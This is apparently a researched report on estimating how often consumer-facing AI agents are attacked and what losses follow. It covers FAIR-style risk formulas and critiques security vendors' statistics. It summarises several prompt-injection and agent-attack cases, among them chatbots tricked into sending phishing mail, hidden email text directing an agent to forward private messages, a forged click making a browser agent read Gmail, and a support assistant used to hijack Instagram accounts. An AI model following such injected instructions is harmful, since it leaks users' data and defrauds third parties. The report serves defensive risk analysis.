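# Security threat exposure of consumer-facing AI agents and how to estimate it

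## Consumer-facing agents and the ways they are attacked

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a browser, a customer database or a payment system, that let it take actions as well as answer questions. A consumer-facing agent is one that the public uses. Companies put some of these agents on websites and in apps to serve customers. Others work for a single consumer, who gives them tasks and often passwords. Both kinds process text from strangers, some of it hostile. An agent's security threat exposure is how often attackers will try to misuse it, how often they will succeed and how much harm they will do when they succeed.

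Password theft and fraud against help desks are much older than language models, but with agents, a sentence can now set off an action. According to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, attackers could already manipulate chatbots with hostile text, while the same trick against an agent can change a company's systems or act in the outside world. The possible damage grows with the agent's permissions.

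### The company's assistant and the consumer's own agent

Meta's support assistant is a large current example of a company-run agent. Meta released it to Facebook and Instagram users in March 2026 (Meta, 2026). It answers questions about accounts, and on Facebook it also resets passwords, changes privacy and profile settings, and files reports of scams and impersonators. Meta also began offering it to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. Simpler assistants on shop websites look up orders, update customer profiles or email customers a copy of the chat. These assistants read whatever the person in the chat types, along with the help pages and customer records the company lets them access, and they act with the company's authority.

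Meta also makes an agent of the other kind, called Muse. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, reported its launch on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States. Users message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can send email, book travel, open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate, and it runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a walled-off computer simulated in software) that also holds the user's data. MK, in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, names OpenClaw, Hermes and Gemini Spark among the other agents that read email and shop for their users. Some consumers give their agents more access than the makers may have planned. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, which follows an Axios report of October 2026, major American banks are finding third-party agents inside customers' accounts,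 in many cases because the customer gave the agent a username and password.

For a company's assistant, the first threat to consider is the user, because the company cannot assume that the person in the chat is who he claims to be. A consumer's own agent normally takes orders only from its owner, and the risk comes from what it reads while it works, such as messages from unknown senders, shop pages, reviews and attachments. A company's assistant faces both risks if it also opens customers' attachments or incoming email.

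### Direct prompt injection

A language model receives its operator's rules, the user's messages and any documents it fetches all as text, with no firm barrier between instructions and other material. Prompt injection exploits this with text written to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the agent directly, usually posing as a customer if the agent is a company's assistant.

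Inti De Ceukelaire, of the security company Intigriti, spent a few weekends in 2026 testing customer-service chatbots this way and earned over $50,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report flaws. Heaton (2026) describes one of his tricks in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* Many chatbots offer to email the customer a transcript from the company's own support mailbox, and some did not properly check who was asking. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on an email to pose as a genuine customer, and added a simple instruction in the chat. The chatbot then sent somebody else what amounted to a phishing email, which the recipient had good reason to trust because it came from the company's real address.

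This was a demonstration by a researcher. If a criminal did the same, the recipient, a third party who may never have used the chatbot, would lose money to a fraud carried out in the company's name. A more mundane misuse harms only the company. Brejlová points out in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* that outsiders can use a simple customer chatbot in place of an AI service they would otherwise pay for.

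### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, product review, email or attachment, rather than talking to the agent directly. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender, with hidden text that tells the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The victim is typically the consumer who uses the agent. Gavish (2026) adds in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may not require the user to type anything. His team, which handles generative AI security at Google, expects to manage the problem continuously rather than solve it once.

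The email theft works only because the agent has access to private data, reads content from strangers, and can send information out. Practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three, for instance by allowing outgoing mail only to approved addresses, prevents this particular theft. It also makes the agent less convenient, since an agent that books travel and answers email needs all three for much of its work.

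Researchers have found hidden instructions for AI models on public web pages, but their presence doesn't show that anyone was harmed. Consumer losses from related scams are easier to document. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes search engines and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, that sent people to fake call centres posing as airlines, travel platforms and banks. A scam like this needs only a false phone number on a page the model relies on, so a count of prompt injections should exclude it unless there is evidence that the page also gave the model instructions.

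### Malicious add-ons

Many agents accept add-ons. Some, called "skills", are packages of instructions, sometimes with program code, that teach the agent a new task. Others connect the agent to an outside service. A malicious add-on can run hostile code, and any text it returns becomes part of the model's input, where it can act as a prompt injection. Some developers steer users towards a directory of vetted tools but still let them add others, and the consumer who installs an add-on bears most of the risk.

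Agents can also be attacked through add-ons that don't belong to them. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security published a demonstration of such an attack on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model operate web pages. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the extension waits for the user to click before it starts any of nine built-in tasks, but never checks that the click is real. Another extension in the same browser can forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high in severity, and as critical for users who have switched on the mode in which the agent acts without asking, because Claude then reads the data silently.

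### Stolen access tokens: the Salesloft Drift breach

The largest incident described here involved Drift, a chat product of the sales-software company Salesloft, but no conversation with an agent. Businesses put Drift on their websites, where it talks to visitors and turns the conversations into sales leads in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. To do this, it needs access to each client's database, which it gets through OAuth tokens. An OAuth token is a string of characters that one service issues to another so that the second can enter an account without the password. Anyone who holds a copy can usually enter too, until somebody revokes it. Drift's cloud systems therefore held tokens for the databases of a great many companies.

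Clari/Salesloft hired investigators from Mandiant and published their findings in its *Trust Center*. They found that the intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June 2025. He downloaded code, added a guest user and looked around. From there he reached Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for Drift customers' connections. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how he entered the GitHub account or why the tokens were in that cloud environment.

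*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's advisory on the campaign, dates the use of the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The attacker exported large volumes of records from many companies' Salesforce databases, then searched them for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. The attacker later deleted the export jobs, but the logs survived. On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens from a related product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce, because the valid tokens gave access to the databases.

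Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, was one of the victims and published an almost minute-by-minute log of the attack. The intruder first logged in to its Salesforce database on 12 August at 22:14. Over the next few days, the intruder counted records and studied how the support system worked, then on 17 August copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the theft. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 access tokens for its own services, which customers had sent when asking for help. It replaced them all and found no sign that they had been misused.

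Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the hackers also held valid tokens for services other than Salesforce, including Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, which removed the chatbot from its clients' websites, and restored it on 16 September. In March 2026, Salesloft announced that it would gradually retire Drift, according to Guilfoyle, writing on the site of another vendor, Kayako.

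The stolen data may have been used in a later attack. Hackers broke into applications from another Salesforce partner, Gainsight, and that breach may have affected more than 200 additional Salesforce databases, according to TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies*. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports that a member of the criminal group ShinyHunters said secrets from the Drift theft had made the break-in possible. This claim rests on a criminal's word, and in the first weeks after the Drift breach, one of Google's analysts had seen no compelling evidence tying that breach to the group.

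The attack harmed Drift's business clients and, through them, the people and firms whose support tickets were in the databases. Testing whether the chatbot resisted hostile messages would not have revealed the danger, because the attack did not use any. The danger depended on how well Salesloft guarded the tokens and what each client had connected to Drift. Sophos (2025), a security company that also used Drift, judged the risk to its customers' data to be much lower because it had never linked Drift directly to Salesforce.

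### Ordinary software flaws

An agent works alongside conventional programs, and a flaw in one of them can let an attack succeed even when the model behaves as its developers intended. The Instagram account thefts of spring 2026 are an example, though they are hard to classify.

Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which pro-Iran hackers appeared to show the method. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the target's home town. He requested a password reset, chose to chat with Meta's AI support assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code, which let him reset the password. The hackers defaced some accounts and took over others for their short names, which could allegedly be resold for more than half a million dollars. According to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers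 to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*, researchers also saw signs that attackers had got into accounts linked to a senior US Space Force figure and to the retailer Sephora.

In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, the company's lawyer wrote that the AI tool had worked properly and that the bug was in a separate piece of code, which failed to check whether the address in the request matched the one on the account. The video makes it look as though someone persuaded a gullible chatbot, but if the lawyer is right, a model that no one could manipulate would still have sent the link. The case also fits a broad definition of direct prompt injection, because the attacker typed a request and the agent carried it out. An estimate can include the case under either heading, as long as it is counted only once.

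The thefts began on 17 April and affected 20,225 people by Meta's count, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Meta switched the tool off on 31 May, the day it discovered the problem. The victims in this case were consumers, but the company also had to secure the accounts and notify the authorities.

### From detection to loss event

Counts of attacks often mix up four things: attempts, detections, successes and loss events. Suppose a man who wants a short Instagram name asks an AI support agent to send a reset link to his own address. His request is an attempt, whether or not it works. If a security rule flags the unfamiliar address and logs it, that is a detection. If the agent still sends the link, the attempt is a success, and the share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate. A loss event is a successful attack in which the company or the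 consumer loses something. Here, that happens if the man takes the account and sells the name. If the owner has switched on two-factor authentication, he can set a new password but can't log in, so the attack succeeds without a loss event.

The rule would also have fired for an honest owner who had lost her old mailbox, producing a detection without an attempted attack. Without the rule, the man could have taken the account without triggering any detections. If he had needed three messages to get his link, a log might show three attempts and three detections for one stolen account. Even the number of stolen accounts can be uncertain. Meta reported 37 affected users in Nebraska and called the number an upper bound, because some of them may have reset their own passwords and logged in to their own accounts.

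## Choosing the loss events, the unit of exposure and the period

An estimate of exposure starts with a written question, before anyone looks for figures. "How likely is it that someone hacks our chatbot?" is too vague, because a hack could mean a rude reply, a stolen refund or a leaked customer database, and these have different causes and very different costs. The many published figures on attacks against AI agents count many different things, so someone who starts with them will probably end up answering whichever question the figures happen to fit.

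Security analysts have a standard method for this, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which breaks a risk down into how often a loss will happen and how large it will be. The *Open FAIR™ Risk Analysis Process Guide*, from the technology standards consortium The Open Group, describes an overly broad question as perhaps the most common fault. Its example starts with the risk that a datacenter stops functioning, and narrows this to the risk that a tornado cuts the power and prevents devices from communicating. An analyst can find out how often tornadoes strike the local power grid, but can't look up how often "loss of functionality" happens.

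Under The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA) Standard*, the analyst describes each loss in one sentence that names the attacker, the target, the observable loss and the party that bears it. For a support assistant, the sentence might be: "A person posing as a customer persuades the assistant to pay a refund he isn't owed, and the retailer loses the money." A thief who gets a parcel sent to his own address needs a separate sentence and estimate. The Open Group recommends splitting the analysis when attackers use different routes or attack at very different rates, and finds that several narrow analyses often take less time than a complicated one.

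### Two invented cases

From here on, this report uses two made-up agents as examples. Case A is a retailer's support assistant that handles 2 million conversations a year. It can look up orders, change delivery addresses and refund up to $100. Case B is a browsing agent with 500,000 users. It reads 2,000 pages a year for each user, or 1 billion page reads a year in total. It can fill in forms and act on sites where its user is logged in.

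The list starts with everything the agent reads, including text that looks internal. The assistant in Case A reads customers' messages, help pages and order records, and an order record may contain a delivery note that a customer wrote. In Case B, nearly everything the agent reads comes from strangers. If it keeps notes between sessions, those belong on the list too. The Frontier Model Forum points out that hostile text can stay in an agent's memory and influence it long after the original page is gone.

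The list should next show each tool's permissions: what data it can reach, what it can change and whether it can send information outside. The loss events mostly follow from these permissions. In Case A, a stranger could learn what a customer bought and where she lives, redirect her parcel, or collect a refund. The $100 limit applies only to refunds, so a redirected $900 laptop costs nine times as much as the largest possible refund. It also matters whether the limit applies to each refund or to a customer's total, since a per-refund limit lets the same person claim repeatedly.

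Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that the authority a company gives an agent affects both how often claims arise and how large they are. An assistant that could only look up orders would have just one of Case A's three loss events, even if it ran on the same model. Case B has many more loss events because the agent can do much of what its user can do on a logged-in site. It makes sense to start with purchases and payments the user didn't ask for, since these have a price, and to estimate stolen data separately.

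The question should also cover how losses will be discovered. A customer whose parcel never arrives will complain within days, but a false refund looks like any other refund in the retailer's accounts. The Open Group counts a loss only once somebody observes it. That rule is practical for valuing losses, but under it a retailer that never audits its refunds will record hardly any false ones, and an estimate based on its records will be too low.

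### Whose loss to count

A FAIR analysis estimates the losses of one party, the "primary stakeholder". The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT) Standard* gives the example of a payment processor that suffers a breach, after which criminals run up charges on consumers' cards. The processor is the primary stakeholder, so the analysis first counts its own costs of investigation and repair. The consumers' losses count only if the consumers react in a way that costs the processor money, such as suing it.

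This is reasonable for a company's budget, but it makes the result a poor measure of harm to the public. The Instagram thefts involved at least three different sums: what the thieves could get for the short names, what the owners lost, and what Meta spent on securing accounts and notifying people. The alleged resale value that Krebs on Security reported covers only the first.

For Case A, the natural choice is to estimate the retailer's losses. For Case B, users bear most of the direct losses, and the company that makes the agent pays only if it reimburses them, loses them as customers or ends up in court. Covering both the business's and the users' losses takes two estimates, and adding them can count the same loss twice. For example, if the retailer replaces a customer's stolen $80 coat, the total loss is still one coat.

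The retailer also has to decide whether to estimate the whole loss or only the part the agent adds, since human staff pay false refunds too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) handles a similar problem by first estimating the baseline risk without language models and then the additional risk with them. A company deciding whether to replace its call centre with an assistant needs the added loss, while one setting aside money for next year's fraud needs the whole amount.

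### A unit for each route of attack

Attempts are counted per unit of exposure. A good unit is recorded in the agent's logs, and its count rises and falls with the opportunities for attack. A rough test is whether doubling the number of units, with everything else unchanged, would about double the number of attempts. If the agent in Case B read twice as many web pages of the same kind, it would meet about twice as many hostile ones. But doubling a company's chatbot conversations would not double the risk that an intruder steals its access tokens, as happened to Drift's clients.

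| Route of attack | Unit of exposure | What counts as an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Conversation | A user tries to make the agent do something it shouldn't do for him |
| Indirect prompt injection on the web | Page read | The agent reads a page containing hostile instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection by email | Message from an unknown sender | The agent reads a message containing hostile instructions |
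| Malicious add-on | Installation | The user installs an add-on that carries hostile code or text |
| Stolen access token | Connection-year (one link to an outside service, kept for a year) | An intruder tries to steal or use the token |
| Ordinary software flaw | System-year | Someone tries to exploit the flaw |

Case A therefore has 2 million units a year for direct prompt injection, and Case B has 1 billion for indirect prompt injection on the web. Readers often find a rate per user easier to grasp, and a rate per page is simple to convert if the number of pages per user is known. If one page read in a million contained hostile instructions, the agents in Case B would meet 1,000 such pages a year, or one for every 500 users. Without the page count, readers couldn't tell whether "one in a million" and "one in 500" described the same danger.

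*A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, 2026), a study of ordinary computers, gives an example of a carefully chosen unit. Peters and Eian used 12 weeks of records from 110,924 machines in 23 organisations that buy security monitoring from Mnemonic, the Norwegian company that employs Peters and Eian. Not every machine appears in every week, so they counted machine-weeks, 952,770 in all, with a machine present for three weeks adding three units. Mnemonic's analysts reported the machine in a security incident in 0.134% of the machine-weeks, or roughly 1,300.

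Peters and Eian predicted these incidents rather than Mnemonic's detection alerts, which an analyst may dismiss. Treating detections as incidents is probably the most common error in work on agents, because detections are much easier to obtain. If the retailer in Case A installs a more sensitive filter, its detections may triple while its losses fall. Even the incidents in the study are not quite losses. The framework lets an analyst define a "cyber loss event" by whatever the data can measure, including a malware detection, and it leaves out the cost of the events.

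### The period

A rate also needs a period. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), another version of the method, treats "once in 20 years" and "a 5% chance in the next 12 months" as equivalent, and neither can be interpreted without its period.

The 0.134% figure covers one week. A machine that faced the same chance every week would have a nearly 7% chance of at least one incident in a year, so reading the figure as a yearly rate would understate the risk by a factor of about 50.

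Scaling up a short period can also greatly overstate the annual total. The Instagram thefts went on for nearly seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*. At that pace, a full year would have brought over 150,000 victims, but Meta switched the tool off. The useful figures are how often such a flaw appears and how many people it harms before someone stops it.

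A year is a sensible period for both invented cases because it matches a company's budget cycle and includes the busy season for returns. In that time, the developer could replace the agent's underlying model, perhaps several times, so the estimate needs a date and a review after any large change.

### The basic formula

With the loss event, the unit and the period settled, the calculation is short:

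**expected yearly loss = N × a × s × L**

N is the number of units of exposure a year, a is the number of attempts per unit, s is the attack success rate and L is the average loss per success. Suppose a small shop's assistant has 100,000 conversations a year, and someone tries to get a false refund in one of every 1,000. That makes 100 attempts a year. If 2% succeed, the shop pays two false refunds of $50 each and loses $100 a year. Multiplying conversations per year by attempts per conversation, successes per attempt and dollars per success gives dollars per year, so the number of detections per customer can't be used for any of these four factors.

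In FAIR, N × a is the "threat event frequency", the number of times attackers act in a period, whether or not they succeed. FAIR has no separate term for N. Separating N is useful for agents because many published figures are rates per page or per message, which readers can multiply by another agent's volume.

L and s correspond roughly to FAIR's "loss magnitude" and "vulnerability". Vulnerability is the chance that an attempt becomes a loss event, while s also includes successes that cause no loss. L must therefore be the average loss over all successes, including those. If half of them cost $80 and the rest cost nothing, L is $40, and using $80 would double the estimate.

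The retailer can sometimes skip most of this. The Open Group advises analysts to work at the highest level for which they have good data. A retailer that knows how many false refunds its assistant paid last year can multiply that number by their average cost, without guessing at a or s. It needs the longer calculation if it has no such records, or if it has since changed the agent or its defences.

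The terms can also move together, although FAIR assumes that its factors are independent. According to The Open Group, whether an attacker acts depends on the gain he expects, the effort required and the risk of getting caught. If the retailer raised its refund limit from $100 to $500, L would rise, and a would probably rise too as attackers heard about it. A thief redirecting parcels will also prefer expensive orders, such as laptops, so the average order value is too low a figure for L.

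### When one flaw harms every customer

A more serious problem is that losses often occur together. A service with 100,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of harm in a given year, would have an average of 1,000 victims a year. If each customer's risk is independent of the others', the total will fall between 900 and 1,100 in almost every year. But if the only danger is a flaw with a 5% chance each year of harming 20,000 customers, the average is still 1,000, even though about 19 years out of 20 have no victims and the other has 20,000.

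Even a weak correlation between customers can make the number of victims much less predictable. If n customers each have a probability p of harm, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the number of victims is np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With 100,000 customers, p at 1% and ρ at 0.001, the term in square brackets is about 101. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it rises about tenfold, from 31 victims to 316.

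Peters and Eian consider independence unlikely even for ordinary machines, and they leave the modelling of changing dependencies to future work. The concern is greater for agents, because all the customers of a service usually use the same model and code. A hostile instruction that works on one copy of the browsing agent in Case B will often work on the others, and if an attacker puts it on a popular page, thousands of users' agents may read it the same afternoon.

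The connection can also extend across companies, as when one theft of tokens from Drift exposed hundreds of its clients. According to *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* (Tom's Hardware), Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon believes insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further upstream.

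Shared flaws are best estimated separately from the main formula, by multiplying the chance of such a flaw in the coming year by the number of customers it would harm before somebody fixed it and by the loss per customer. With a 5% chance, 20,000 customers and $60 each, the expected loss is $60,000 a year. The company would actually lose either nothing or $1.2 million, so the estimate should state both the amount and the chance. The FAIR Institute accepts results in this form, and a finance director can do more with "a 5% chance of losing $1.2 million in the next 12 months" than with the average.

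## Reading a security vendor's figure

The formula uses the number of attempts per unit and the attack success rate, and many of the published figures for both come from security vendors. Vendors see traffic that outsiders can't, and they publish their findings partly to sell protection. The figures may be right, but a headline usually omits details that an estimate depends on.

Six questions recover most of them:

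1. Whom did the vendor observe? They might be paying customers, decoy machines, hacked companies that asked for help, or managers who filled in a questionnaire.
2. What was the sensor? A prompt filter, an email scanner and a manager's memory all miss different things.
3. What counts as one event? It could be a message, a session of many messages, or a company with at least one incident.
4. What period does the figure cover, and why does it start there?
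5. What did the vendor divide by?
6. What did the vendor leave out? The usual gaps are the sample size, the detector's error rate, and any change in the customers or the detector along the way.

Suppose a vendor announces that it blocked 3 million prompt injections last quarter. That is one in 100 messages if it screened 300 million, but one in 100,000 if it screened 300 billion. A good test is to rewrite the headline as a full sentence: "Between [dates], [sensor] flagged [X] of [Y] messages at [companies]." If the total number of messages is missing, the figure can't supply the attempts per unit in the formula.

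### Telemetry, decoys, casework and surveys

Telemetry is the data a security product sends back from the systems it protects. It covers a lot of real traffic, and can be used to calculate a rate if the vendor also publishes the total. But it describes only organisations that bought the product, or households for consumer vendors such as Gen. It also counts detections, which include false alarms and leave out the attacks the product missed.

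A decoy server, or honeypot, imitates a real system but has no legitimate users, which removes most false alarms. GreyNoise, a company that tracks scanning and attacks across the internet, reports a much-quoted honeypot count in *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*. Its decoys imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines, and captured 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026.

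According to SOCRadar's *Enumeration Campaign*, 80,469 of the sessions, or 88% of the total, took place in the 12 days from 28 December to 8 January. That is about 6,700 a day, compared with roughly 100 a day for the rest of the period. Multiplying the total by three to get a yearly figure assumes two more bursts of the same size.

GreyNoise identified two campaigns in the data. In one, attackers tried to make the servers connect to addresses that the attackers controlled. Most of these attacks had the same signature, which suggests automated tools, according to SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm*. They also relied on infrastructure built for security testing, so researchers may be behind some of the attacks. In the other campaign, attackers looked for badly configured proxy servers that would let them use commercial language models through somebody else's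 account.

A company that runs its own model server can learn from these sessions what strangers will try if it leaves the server open to the internet. To estimate a rate per server, it would also need the number of decoys, since 91,403 sessions would average about 9,100 per decoy with ten decoys and 91 with a thousand. The count has little relevance to the two invented agents, because none of the sessions involved someone posing as a customer to get a refund or a browsing agent reading a hostile page.

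Casework comes from investigators who examine actual breaches. They can establish how an intruder got in, how long the intrusion lasted and what was taken, as they did after the Drift theft. But they see only breaches that victims noticed, and only some of those become public. *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from the research arm of the Israeli security company Check Point, lists an AI support chatbot at Sears Home Services that left 3.7 million records exposed, including recordings and transcripts of phone calls. A retailer can conclude from this case that an assistant can expose data on that scale, but it can't estimate its own chance of such a leak without knowing how many similar chatbots leaked nothing. Exposed records also may never have been stolen.

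Surveys can include companies that no single vendor's sensors cover, and they can collect data on costs. The results depend heavily on how the questions are worded, particularly if one question combines "confirmed or suspected" incidents. If 10 of 100 responding companies have confirmed an incident and another 50 suspect one, the headline figure would be 60%, six times the confirmed share. A company with 40 incidents also counts the same as a company with one. At best, then, a survey gives the share of companies that think they had at least one incident, not the number of attempts. Companies that monitor their agents closely may also look worse than those that never check.

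### Check Point's fivefold rise

The most prominent vendor figure on prompt injection in 2026 comes from Check Point Research's annual report. Check Point's detections of long malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of everything observed, while the rate for short payloads stayed broadly stable. If the May figure was just under 1%, the March figure was just under 0.2%. Readers can only partly answer the six questions from the passage and its chart.

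| Question | What the passage and chart give | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Systems that Check Point AI Security monitors | How many customers, and whether any of their agents serve consumers |
| Sensor? | A detector of malicious prompts | How often it flags harmless text or misses an attack |
| One event? | A detection of a long payload | Where "long" begins, and whether it describes the hostile text or the whole prompt |
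| Period? | January to May, with the rise measured from March | Whether the customers or the detector changed |
| Divided by? | "Everything observed", plotted as a median rate | All prompts or only long ones, and a median of what |

The rise could mean different things depending on the denominator. Suppose a customer's agents process a million prompts a month. In March, 50,000 of them are long, and the detector flags 4% of those, or 2,000, which is 0.2% of all prompts. By May, the customer has given its agents more documents to read, so 250,000 prompts are long. The detector still flags 4% of them, or 10,000, which is 1% of all prompts. Detections have risen fivefold, although a long prompt is no more likely to be flagged than before. If Check Point divided by long prompts alone, however, the share of long prompts it flagged did rise fivefold.

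Check Point Research's web summary of the report gives the figure as a share of "observed prompts", which suggests a share of all prompts, but the chart's caption, a detection rate "by payload size", fits either reading. The innocent explanation is worth taking seriously because companies' prompts grew as they adopted agents, according to the report, and came to include large blocks of web pages, documents and output from other tools.

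If the chart shows a median across customers, readers can't multiply it by total traffic to get the number of detections. Suppose three customers each process a million prompts, and the detector flags 0.1%, 1% and 10% of them respectively. The median is 1%, but the detector flagged 3.7% of the three million prompts. The chart could equally show a median across days, in which case a short burst of attacks might barely affect it.

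Check Point also infers the type of attack from its length. It calls large payloads "more typical" of attacks through outside content and describes the pattern as consistent with indirect prompt injection becoming an operational threat. This is plausible because an agent that reads a hostile web page takes in the whole page. However, a user can also paste a long direct injection into a chat window, and the hostile part of a web page may be a single sentence.

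Check Point's promotional page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026), drops this caution in its headline, "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months". The sentence below it goes back to detections of longer payloads, but a reader who quotes only the headline misreports detections as attacks and long prompts as indirect injections. On its blog, Check Point (2026) keeps the word "detections" but describes the increase as consistent with indirect injection becoming a routine attack path.

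Check Point's 1% figure is a share of prompts, so an estimate based on it depends on how many prompts each conversation contains. For Case A's 2 million conversations, it gives 20,000 attempts a year if each conversation has one prompt and 100,000 if each has five. For Case B, it gives 10 million hostile pages a year, or 20 per user, but only if reading a web page carries the same risk as an average prompt at one of Check Point's customers, and nothing in the report supports that assumption. The figure does give a company a good reason to check whether its own agents are taking in more outside text than they did in the spring.

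### High-risk prompts are not attacks

Check Point also publishes the percentage of prompts that are "high-risk", which is easy to confuse with the first figure. A high-risk prompt sends sensitive company, personal or regulated data to an outside AI service, typically because an employee has pasted in a contract or a customer list. This doesn't require an attacker, so the percentage can't be used as an attempt rate for a consumer-facing agent.

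It is useful to compare the versions of the figure that Check Point has published. Check Point Research found that 3.45% of prompts, or about one in 29, were high-risk between January and May 2026. Business Services had the highest rate of any industry, at 5.91%, or one in 17. On its promotional page, Check Point says that "1 in 17 AI Prompts" carry a serious risk, without mentioning that this is the rate for the worst industry.

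The report also describes a rise from 2% of prompts in October 2025 to 4% in May 2026, and concludes that organisations have reached a new, higher baseline. The promotional page calls this a doubling "in a year", although it took place over seven months. Later figures don't fit a new baseline very well. *Check Point warns of rising cyber attacks & AI risk* (Mitchell, 2026) reports 2.3% for August, and *Risky GenAI use and ransomware see a rise in cyberattacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports 2.5% for September and 2.9% for October.

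Comparing October 2025 with October 2026 gives a much smaller rise, of roughly a quarter. The rate in October 2025 was one in 44 prompts, according to TechandBiz's article on that month's Check Point figures. A year later it was about one in 35. Check Point's *Global Cyber Attacks Increase in November 2025 Driven by Ransomware Surge* also gives one in 35 for November 2025, so a comparison starting that month would show hardly any change.

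The monthly bulletins and the annual report don't seem to measure quite the same thing. The annual report has organisations using an average of ten AI applications a month, while the August and October bulletins have seven. In Business Services, the rate fell from 6.98% in May to 3.5% in August, which is very fast for an entire industry. Employees may have become more careful over the summer, but a different set of customers or a change in the classifier could produce the same drop. Until Check Point explains it, the May and August figures don't belong on one trend line.

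The bulletins also report that high-risk prompts affected 90% of the organisations that regularly use these tools. When 2.9% of prompts are high-risk, a share that large is almost inevitable because organisations send so many prompts. A company with 100 users who each send 70 prompts a month sends 7,000. Even if each prompt independently had only a one in 1,000 chance of being high-risk, the company would have a 99.9% chance of at least one that month. Any "share of organisations affected" rises with the size of the organisations and the length of the period.

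### What is an "attack"?

Check Point's best-known figure covers cyberattacks of all kinds. Check Point (2026) announced in January that organisations faced an average of 1,968 attacks each per week in 2025, 70% more than in 2023. That is about 102,000 attacks a year per organisation. No company suffers that many break-ins, so nearly all of the attacks counted must not have led to one.

Neither the press release nor the web summary of Check Point Research's *Cyber Security Report 2026* (2026) defines an attack, though the summary refers readers to the full report for the methodology. The closest the monthly press material comes to a definition is a statement that the attack data are stored on ThreatCloud, which collects information from Check Point's sensors. Those sensors cover networks, email, personal computers, phones and cloud services, so an "attack" could be anything from a blocked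 email to an attempt to exploit a flaw in a server.

A vendor's attack figure depends on what the vendor counts as an attack. In August 2026 Check Point classified one email in 112 as phishing, according to Mitchell. At that rate, a medium-sized firm with 500 employees who each receive 400 emails a week would get nearly 1,800 phishing emails a week. If each email counted as an attack, email alone would bring the firm close to the worldwide average. If an entire phishing campaign counted as one attack, the same emails might add only a few dozen attacks.

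An organisation is also a poor denominator for measuring exposure, because a university with 40,000 students and a dental practice with six employees each count once. Gibson reports that education was the most attacked sector in October 2026, with 5,934 attacks a week per organisation, and links this to large user populations and open networks. Ranking sectors by attacks per user might give a different order.

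The averages also vary widely by region. In November 2025, Check Point's regional averages ranged from 1,449 weekly attacks per organisation in North America to 3,048 in Latin America. In October 2026, when the worldwide average was 2,550, organisations in Nigeria faced an average of 6,676 and those in South Africa 2,191. The worldwide average also changes quickly. It was 2,422 in August, rose to about 2,800 in September and fell 9% in October.

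This figure is almost useless for Case A. It doesn't separate attacks on AI agents from other attacks, and it isn't tied to the number of conversations an assistant handles. A retailer could use the series to see whether attacks on Check Point's customers are broadly increasing, if the definition and the mix of customers have stayed the same.

### Lakera's 30 days

Lakera, an AI security firm that Check Point owns, published an analysis of attacks on early agents over 30 days in late 2025. Accounts differ on where the data came from. In its own article, Lakera says it looked at applications protected by its filter, Lakera Guard, and at interactions in Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a public game in which players try to trick AI agents. Two other descriptions don't mention the game. The download page for Lakera's *Q4 2025 Agent Security Trends Report* describes a snapshot of "production attack traffic",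 meaning traffic to applications in actual use, and eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026* refers to "customer environments".

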